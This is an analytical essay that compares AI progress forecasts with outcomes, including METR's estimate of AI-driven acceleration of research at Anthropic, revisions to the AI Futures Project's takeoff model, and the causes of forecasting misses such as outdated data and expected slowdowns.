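His new forecast soon looked too slow. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, and he gave about a 25% chance to a scenario that required doubling every 96 days on average. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

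### Robustness and the economy

In Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting contest, adversarial robustness was the only area where progress was slower than forecasters expected. Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to fool it, for example by changing an image in ways too subtle for a person to notice. The contest tested this in image classifiers. This is a single result, but it suggests that forecasters shouldn't assume reliability will improve as fast as capability.

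Forecasts about the economy did not all err in the same direction. Todd says that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, but he and most other forecasters hadn't expected any by now. Revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI's help both grew faster than forecast. According to Todd, developments that company leaders predicted within six months took six to eighteen months.

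One slow result fell outside its stated range. The FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was below the middle half of the Metaculus distribution. The table compares it with the other cases.

| Forecast | What the forecaster stated | Outcome | Outside a stated range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training computation | single value for a past trend | about half as many doublings a year over 2010–2022 | no range |
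| Experts, METR's first trial | single values, 38–39% less time | 19% more time | no range |
| *AI 2027* | one scenario | 70–90% of its pace | no range |
| Greenblatt, eight-hour horizon | a possibility for August 2025 | about six months late | no range |
| Metaculus, FrontierMath | 50% range, 52–78.5% | 41% | yes |

### Are slow misses rarer?

The table understates how often inputs came in slower than forecast, because people who expect fast progress have often published a single number or a story, with no range to check the result against. Many of the forecasts that were too slow came from tournaments and panels that asked for percentiles, so they did have ranges.

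Slow misses also take longer to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range of 2028 to 2060 for some milestone. If AI reaches it in 2026, the miss is clear that year, but if AI never reaches it, nobody can record a miss until 2060. If we count misses on arrival dates today, most will therefore be fast ones, even if the forecasters' errors are evenly balanced.

Neither problem affects questions about a test score on a fixed date, and fast errors are still more common on those questions. In both the 2022 tournament and AI Digest's survey for 2025, more AI results were above the median forecast than below it. Both sets of forecasts are small and their errors are related, but they suggest that slow errors on capability have been less common since 2021, as well as less visible.

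Many of the slow cases depend on how people and institutions respond to AI or on how well it works in a particular setting. These include programmers' working time, public concern, Chinese government policy and robustness. The delays that AI researchers now expect for surgery and truck driving also fit, because those jobs leave little room for mistakes. Revenue is an exception, since it depends on millions of customers changing their habits but still exceeded the forecasts.

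The other common reason inputs came in slower than their ranges is that forecasters extrapolated steep growth rates from short records, and the current estimate for training computation could be the next example. Epoch AI still estimates that it grows fivefold a year. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If both rates continue, the largest training run's share of new chips will have to double every year. Growth in the largest known run has already slowed. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 more than a year later, while fivefold annual growth would have led to a run of more than 2.5 × 10^27 by then.

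## How was the forecast of AI's help to AI research overtaken?

In August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project updated their model of how AI speeds up AI research. Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI's help would make overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI's help had already reached that level.

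AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's help speeds up overall AI progress. In August, the model calculated it from other inputs. In November, the forecasters used it as an input to decide which of the model's simulations to keep.

The new value came from METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the August forecast may have been right.

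### From faster coding to faster progress

The AI Futures Model simulates software research at a leading AI company. Human programmers and AI agents supply coding labor, which turns ideas into experiments. Experiments also need computing power, so coding labor becomes less useful as it grows faster than the supply of computing power. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on its "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting results.

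What the company learns improves its algorithms, although each improvement takes more research than the last. Better algorithms and larger training runs then raise effective compute, which makes the next AI system better at both coding and research taste. The company uses that system in its next round of research.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, divides the process into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder. The second ends with the "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. One milestone on the way is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

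### Why 1.7 times is a lot

Making a company's researchers 1.7 times as productive would speed up its overall progress by much less than 1.7 times. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a simpler model than the AI Futures Project's.

Faster research improves algorithms, but it doesn't directly make training runs grow faster. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of progress, an overall acceleration of *A* requires

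acceleration of algorithmic progress = 1 + (*A* − 1) / *s*

Cotra thinks that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to algorithms contributing between two-thirds and one-half of progress. With the same shares, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require algorithms to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast.

Algorithmic progress also depends on computation for experiments as well as researchers' labor. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so speeding it up by a given factor requires speeding up labor by the square of that factor. An overall acceleration of 1.7 therefore requires researchers to work 4.2 to 5.8 times as fast. If researchers work only 1.7 times as fast, algorithms improve √1.7 ≈ 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by a factor of only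 1.15 to 1.2.

Even these numbers are too low once the faster pace has lasted a while, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes a labor speed-up of 4 to 9 times at first and perhaps 10 times after several months. She means that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, not that there would be ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

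### The forecast before November

The December 2025 model put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the April 2025 model had. Most of the shift came from modeling AI's help with research differently, particularly from expecting less of a speed-up before coding was fully automated, and less of it came from new evidence about AI.

Kokotajlo felt uneasy about the result. His intuition, based on the previous five years of progress, was that full coding automation was at most five years away. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model.

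The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. After the forecasters adopted a shorter doubling time for the time horizon, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Lifland and colleagues wanted to rely less on the time horizon, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the capability level at which coding becomes fully automated. One extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolated "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

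An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. With those inputs, uplift would reach the required level in 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, in May 2028.

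The present uplift was very hard to estimate. METR's second developer experiment had central estimates of 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the result by about a year. In the staff surveys, reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower than that in the surveys.

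With everything included, the three forecasters gave these dates for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods of setting the model gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods fed into the same model of how coding help turns into faster progress, so the dates could agree even if that part was wrong.

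### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

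The main public evidence is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Reasonable changes to the analysis gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

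The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and that its rate hadn't changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation.

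Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

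The full evidence wouldn't have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. The 80% figure is especially hard to establish because it depends on how fast Anthropic would progress without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section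 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### What changes at 1.3

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number. The index shows an acceleration of 1.9, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives

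1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The table repeats the calculation for other values, including a lower share for AI.

| Total acceleration | Where the figure comes from | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | low end of what METR found plausible | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | index with all developers' models | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | index with Anthropic's models | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgment | 1.80 | 1.50 |
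| 3 | high end of what METR found plausible | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Kokotajlo's distribution gave less than a 4% chance to 1.7 or more, so 1.7 is outside his 90% range. The other forecasters' distributions were less aggressive than his, so if 1.7 is right, the true value was above all of their ranges.

If the total acceleration was only 1.3, AI's part was about 1.24, which would fit earlier expectations. By Cotra's method, a factor of 1.24 requires researchers to work roughly twice as fast, and Kokotajlo had already assumed in August that AI doubled the speed of coding. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

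METR didn't attach a probability to its range of 1.3 to 3. If it was an 80% range, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centered on 2, and AI's share was exactly 80%, there is a little under a 60% chance that AI-attributable acceleration was 1.7 or more. So the forecast probably missed, but this is much less certain than for the tournament's forecast of training costs, where the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of almost six for the forecast to have been right.

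### Keeping only the paths that fit

The forecasters had to revise their dates before they knew what was wrong with the model. They ran the simulations with the model and its input distributions unchanged, and kept only those in which AI-attributable acceleration matched the new estimate for November 2026. They then checked when the superhuman AI researcher arrived in the remaining simulations.

Out of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs, for example, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7 by November. These tend to combine several extreme input values, such as AI with unusually good research taste and ideas that stay easy to find. Filtering therefore changes the inputs indirectly, by making a value more likely if simulations with that value tend to reach 1.7 on time.

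The median arrival date in the filtered simulations was February 2027, three months after the forecast. The forecasters also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered simulations, 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Help with research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
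| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of their speed-up, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Only one of its two dates allows for uncertainty about the inputs. In the third row, one date assumes that staff reports are accurate, and the other assumes that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model applies only if software research can keep accelerating without more chips.

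The filtered date is the earliest partly because the simulations that passed the filter start with more advanced AI. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. These simulations also include the further acceleration that the straight-line method leaves out.

Adding a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, made the dates later, because many simulations that reached 1.7 in November had been rising more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Even at that slower pace, the excess over 1 doubled about every 3.3 months.

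Filtering treats 1.7 as a known fact. A forecaster who had given it less than a 4% chance would normally also consider that the measurement might be too high, and would settle between the old forecast and the filtered one. The forecasters' final judgments were less extreme than the February date. They all thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Before November, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

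In August, AI's help with research was one of the quantities furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but according to the new estimate it was five months ahead.

### Where the model may have gone wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding when AI is close to full automation.

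AI's help to AI research must also have grown recently by a larger factor per point on the capability index than before. The August method extended a steady exponential trend, although the forecasters expected actual growth to be somewhat faster.

Research taste may be another cause, since the simulations that match the estimate usually have more of it. In August, Halstead had mentioned preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 equaled human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The forecasting model didn't use such results to predict when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland had raised his inputs for research taste slightly because of the same research, while Kokotajlo, whose input was already higher, had left his unchanged.

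### How much of the acceleration was due to AI?

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computation for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. If Anthropic did so, those chips explain part of the acceleration.

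Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

Doubling the computation for experiments relative to its trend multiplies algorithmic progress by 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37. Tadepalli puts the multiplier for overall progress at 1.24, which implies that algorithms account for about two-thirds of overall progress.

With these numbers, an overall acceleration of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast. Researchers would have to work about 4.8 times as fast if only labor changed, but only 2.4 times as fast if the company increased computation for experiments in proportion. In the second case, the faster labor alone would produce an overall acceleration of about 1.4, or 44% of the total. That fits Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), which puts AI's share below 50%.

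An acceleration of 1.4 due to AI would be much less surprising than 1.7, and might have been consistent with the August forecast. One could reply that the company bought the extra computation because AI had made its researchers more productive, so AI still caused the acceleration indirectly. That is a reasonable account of the past year, but it is less useful for forecasts, because a company can't keep multiplying its chips as quickly as it can improve software.

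Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have become as fast as the estimate requires. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up by October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, while Cotra noted that they were surprisingly close to the factor of 10 she had calculated. But Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. Tadepalli suspects that the staff would reject both claims.

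OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts both answers to a labor speed-up of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the higher estimates. The researchers compared today's AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out what GPT-5.2 already contributed, and they work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be a little higher than 1.3. Still, asking people what they would give up is probably better than asking them for a multiple, since the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

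Competition between companies is some indirect evidence of how much AI helps AI research. Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up on public tests, even though DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that if AI's help were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which matter most for research.

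### Objections to the model's structure

A physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025, about the April version. One target was the assumption that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The lengths of the doublings then add up to a finite total:

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

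If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. The assumed shape of the curve therefore largely determines the arrival date, and titotal saw little evidence for that shape. He also objected that the model's speed-ups from AI before full coding automation were poorly justified.

In the December 2025 post, the forecasters justify the accelerating curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. That argument supports some eventual acceleration, but not any particular rate or starting date. The new model lets users replace the accelerating curve with an ordinary exponential or slower growth. By August the forecasters themselves listed disagreement over this curve as a major weakness of the time-horizon method, because it could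 lead to "vastly different predictions".

In December, the forecasters lowered their estimates of the early speed-ups, moving closer to titotal's position. If METR's estimate is right, that change made the forecast worse. The objection that the old numbers lacked support could still have been sound, since the evidence from inside Anthropic didn't exist yet.

In a newer objection, Tadepalli argues that METR's findings provide no evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon become an AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which faster research can't supply.

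ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested a related idea with a variant of the AI Futures Project's model. It separates two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, which AI can practice because the answer eventually becomes clear. The other is judging whether a better score reflects something useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project's model has research taste improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The variant keeps that rate for the first kind and uses 0.5 for the second.

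Top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029 with the slower rate and in June 2027 with 3 for both kinds. The 0.5 is a guess, as is much of the original model, but changing this one input moves the date by 20 months without changing METR's estimate.

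## What caused the misses?

Most of the misses had several causes. Forecasters relied on thin or outdated data, expected fast growth to slow, or gave ranges that assumed a trend would continue. Events after the forecasts, such as new training methods, also account for part of the error. AI's help with AI research is too recent to explain most of the misses.

There are seven candidate causes:

- Trend change left out: the range expressed how well a line fitted past data and ignored the chance that the trend would change.
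- Unsuitable data: the forecaster relied on a small or outdated dataset, sometimes from a different task.
- Expected slowdown: the forecaster thought fast growth would fall back toward a normal rate.
- Changed conditions: investors put far more money into AI after ChatGPT, and developers adopted new training methods from 2024.
- Redefinition: people later measured a somewhat different quantity.
- Overcorrection: forecasters reacted too strongly to an earlier miss.
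- Feedback: AI progress sped up the research that produces AI progress.

In the table, "yes" means measurements or the forecasters' explanations directly support the cause. "Partly" means the cause accounts for some of the error, and "possible" means it fits the error but lacks direct evidence.

| Case | Trend change left out | Unsuitable data | Expected slowdown | Changed conditions | Redefinition | Over-correction | Feedback |
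|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, 2022 tournament | – | partly | yes | partly | – | partly | – |
| Growth in spending, Direct Approach | – | – | possible | – | partly | – | – |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Cotra | – | yes | partly | partly | partly | – | – |
| Stock of text, 2022 estimate | yes | partly | – | partly | partly | – | – |
| Famous math problem, December 2024 survey | – | – | possible | possible | – | – | possible |
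| Math and programming tests, Todd | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | possible |
| Time horizon, trend since 2019 | yes | – | – | yes | partly | – | possible |
| Training computation, OpenAI 2018 | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Programmers' speed, METR's first trial | – | possible | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI's help to AI research, August 2026 | – | partly | partly | possible | – | possible | yes |

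The listed causes are weakest at explaining the programmers' forecasts in METR's first trial. Experts may have judged AI tools by their results on easier or less familiar code, but nobody recorded why they all expected a speed-up.

### Ranges that assumed the trend would last

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year, and a statistician knows the growth rate to within 10%, so that the 90% range is 0.9 to 1.1 doublings a year. If the trend continues for five years, the quantity will grow by a factor of between

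2^4.5 ≈ 23 and 2^5.5 ≈ 45

If there is also a 20% chance that the growth rate doubles at the start, the 90% range covering both possibilities runs from 23 to about 1,400, because two doublings a year for five years multiply the quantity by about 1,000. The top of the range is then roughly 60 times the bottom instead of twice, but the median only rises from 32 to 34. A forecaster who ignores the possible change can therefore have a good best guess and a range that is much too narrow.

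A 90% range leaves out the top 5% of outcomes, so a very small chance of a change would make little difference to the range. At a 4% chance, the range would reach only 52. The forecaster has to decide whether the chance is clearly above 5%.

For AI it probably is. Astral Codex Ten counts only two kinks in the history of AI's main trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. If one change in the 16 years since 2010 is typical, the chance of another within five years is about 27%, though this estimate is weak because it rests on one event. The example's doubling of the growth rate is realistic, because METR's doubling time for time horizons since 2024 is less than half its doubling time since 2019.

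The interval around METR's older trend did not allow for such a change. OpenAI's 2018 trend changed in the opposite direction. For the stock of training text, the estimation method became outdated rather than the trend, but the effect on the range was the same.

This cause doesn't explain the misses in the 2022 tournament. Its participants weren't reporting the error of a trend line, and their forecasts of training costs would have been more accurate if they had extended one.

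### Thin and outdated data

Cotra's rate for algorithmic efficiency is the clearest case of unsuitable data. The ImageNet study behind it fitted a line to six networks, all trained to recognize photographs. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that the whole forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers, but only as an aside in a critique of Cotra's hardware assumptions.

The tournament's question about hardware prices linked to a Wikipedia article with old prices, and many participants didn't look for newer ones. According to one team's notes, which Hadshar reprints, five of its eight forecasters used faulty data. As a result, many predicted future prices higher than those chip makers had already achieved. The team thought the difference in data fully explained why its members disagreed so widely about 2024.

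Cotra's hardware prices were out of date too. She had called them the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts. In 2022 she listed three corrections to her starting point:

- She had used a chip from 2018, and its successor, released just after her report, did 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar.
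- She had used a rental price, but large companies paid 2 to 3 times less.
- She had assumed that developers used a third of a chip's capacity, and they had since reached perhaps half.

Multiplied together, the corrections make computation 6 to 14 times cheaper than she had assumed.

Old data usually makes AI progress look slower than it is, because the field improves every year. The tournament team that thought training costs were stuck at $10 million relied on old data, and the AI Digest survey used an outdated revenue figure. Unrelated errors of this kind can therefore all push the forecast date later. Having too little data can mislead in either direction. For example, OpenAI's short record from 2012 to 2017 ended with one unusually large training run, which made growth look too fast.

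### Growth that was supposed to fade

One tournament team discussed whether ImageNet efficiency could keep improving at the pace that had produced a 44-fold gain. In notes that Hadshar quotes, the team wrote that such a rate was very hard to sustain and that "such levels usually revert to the mean". It also thought continued growth was plausible because the technology was young.

Noisy measurements tend to revert to the mean because a very high value is usually part luck, and the luck won't repeat. There is much less reason to expect this of a rate that has lasted for years. In an invented example, technologies differ in their underlying growth rates, and luck in any single year varies as much as those rates do. After one unusually fast year, the best guess is that luck accounts for half of the excess. After seven years averaging that same rate, the best guess is only an eighth, and the ImageNet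 gain had also taken seven years.

A growth rate can still fall for real reasons, such as too little money or too few improvements left to find. Some participants gave such reasons, but one team admitted it had found no plausible way to choose between stagnation and continued growth. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians showed no sign of beating a simple extension of the trend.

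Todd made a milder version of the mistake in early 2025, when he set many forecasts halfway between the old pace of progress and the faster pace since 2024. The midpoint is a reasonable best guess for someone who can't tell which pace will continue, but a narrow range around it may exclude both of the likely outcomes. Todd also gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up further. He says he had corrected his approach by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

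Kokotajlo's August 2026 input for AI's help with coding also leaned toward slower growth. After correcting Anthropic's staff surveys for one unusually strong model, Lifland and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five months. With 3.5 months, his simple formula would have given a date about six months earlier. He had good reason to be cautious, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

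### What changed after the forecasts

The investment boom after ChatGPT explains less of the participants' error than it seems to. They couldn't have known about it, because the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI had probably already spent more on training GPT-4 than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. Training costs also grew at about the same rate after ChatGPT as before, so the boom may have funded the existing trend rather than accelerated it.

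New training methods explain more of the errors in forecasts of test scores. Todd's two clear misses were in mathematics and programming, where reasoning models improved rapidly from late 2024.

Commentators disagree about whether these methods also explain the error in Bio Anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had argued that some new approach to AI would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such shift has happened. In its view, the 2024 change was probably too small to matter in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude, and it affected a quantity that Cotra wasn't measuring. Some critics answer that reasoning models are the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, because they improve results without a matching increase in training computation. Epoch's estimate of threefold yearly gains in efficiency supports Astral Codex Ten on this point, because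 it leaves out reasoning models and is already far above Cotra's 1.3.

AI's help with AI research came too late to explain most of the misses. Cotra dates the doubling of Anthropic's pace to the year beginning in October 2025, and says a mix of causes may have started it. AI's help therefore can't explain errors about training costs in 2024, the stock of text or the efficiency of older models. It might have contributed to the mathematical results of September 2026, but METR's evidence concerns Anthropic, and an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

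Ignoring feedback can make a forecast too fast as well as too slow. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that humans were achieving the current pace of progress without AI's help. Lifland and colleagues changed this assumption because it underestimated how fast effective compute was growing. As a result, the model had overestimated how much each increase in effective compute improved results, which made its forecast dates too early.

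Changes in definition widened several gaps but probably didn't create any of them alone. For example, counting repeated text raised the estimate of the stock, but the old range would have been too low even without it. Definitions can also change unannounced. The AI Futures Project's documents had implied that its dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters had assumed no such delays. In August 2026 they agreed to assume that development would go as fast as technically possible. Comparing their newer dates with the earlier ones therefore mixes the two definitions.

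### Overcorrection

The failure of OpenAI's 2018 trend influenced forecasts four years later. According to one tournament team, the trend implied that the largest experiment of 2021 should cost $200 million to $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The team concluded that costs "seem to have flattened out". It also cited an AI Impacts note that the trend could last only a few more years, and calculated that if the trend continued, a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' total budgets.

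The team was right to reject the 2018 trend, but it wrongly took the absence of very fast growth as evidence that costs would barely grow. Training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, GPT-3's $4.6 million would become about $250 million by the end of 2024, which is much closer to the estimate for GPT-4.5 than the superforecasters' $35 million is. But only one team is known to have argued this way, and other participants pointed to budget cuts or a shortage of text, so it is unclear how much of the error came from overcorrection.

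The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model is a less certain example. It put full coding automation years later than the April 2025 model had, largely because its estimate of the help from AI was lower. The project's April 2026 update then moved the dates earlier, with Lifland's median going from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In that reversal, the forecasters shortened the doubling time of the time horizon but kept their lower estimate of AI's help, so it isn't evidence that December's change was wrong. The earlier model hadn't clearly missed either, since its forecast dates were still in the future. Only METR's work at Anthropic bears directly on the December change, and its estimate is too uncertain to show whether the change was a mistake.

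Lifland's assessment changed quickly. In August 2026 he was glad that in 2025 he had set his median date for the superhuman coder later than his model's. Three months later he expected the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027.

Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they overcorrect, their revisions tend to alternate between earlier and later, and if they underreact, their revisions tend to go in the same direction. In December 2025 Kokotajlo moved his dates later, and in April, August and November 2026 he moved them earlier. The reversal in April looks like overcorrection, but the three 2026 revisions together look more like a slow reaction to evidence of fast progress. Three revisions would go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

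### Many errors or one shock?

The misses are weaker evidence about how forecasters set their ranges if one unexpected event caused most of them. The best evidence for such an event is that forecasters erred in the same direction within a subject but not across subjects. Tournament participants underestimated AI on all four tests with known results, and overestimated two climate technologies. Something specific to AI must have surprised them, since they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Better language models are an obvious candidate because they raised test scores, attracted customers and gave investors a reason to pay for larger training runs.

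The inputs to Bio Anchors seem to contain several separate errors. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's rate for algorithmic efficiency accounts for 58% of the combined gap between three of her growth rates and Epoch's figures. Leaving out the growing length of training runs accounts for 28%, and her rate for hardware spending accounts for 14%. These shares exclude hardware prices, which Astral Codex Ten judged to be about right.

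Only the gap in spending, the smallest of the three, clearly depends on how much investors came to believe in AI. The efficiency estimate rests mostly on models released before ChatGPT, and Cotra's error on efficiency came from her choice of source. She left out the length of training runs. The 2022 estimate of the text supply was wrong because of a mistaken belief about which text a model could learn from.

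All of these errors made the forecast date later, which Astral Codex Ten calls unfortunate. This isn't a remarkable coincidence, because three independent errors will all fall in the same direction a quarter of the time, and outdated data makes that more likely.

A common cause fits the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 much better. The misses on mathematics, programming and the time horizon all followed from faster improvement in the same models, and AI's help with research probably grew for the same reason. One shock can't explain all ten cases in the table, but they are best treated as about six separate errors: one each for training costs (including the Direct Approach's spending input), algorithmic efficiency, text, the 2018 trend, programmers' speed and capability since 2024.

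### Did modelers choose inputs to get a respectable date?

Some critics of Bio Anchors suspect that Cotra had a conclusion in mind before she chose the inputs. They think she could not easily have concluded, in a long report for a large foundation, that transformative AI was ten years away. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, they suspect, she would have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again, without meaning to deceive anyone. They note that she had a lot of freedom in choosing inputs. In 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to new events.

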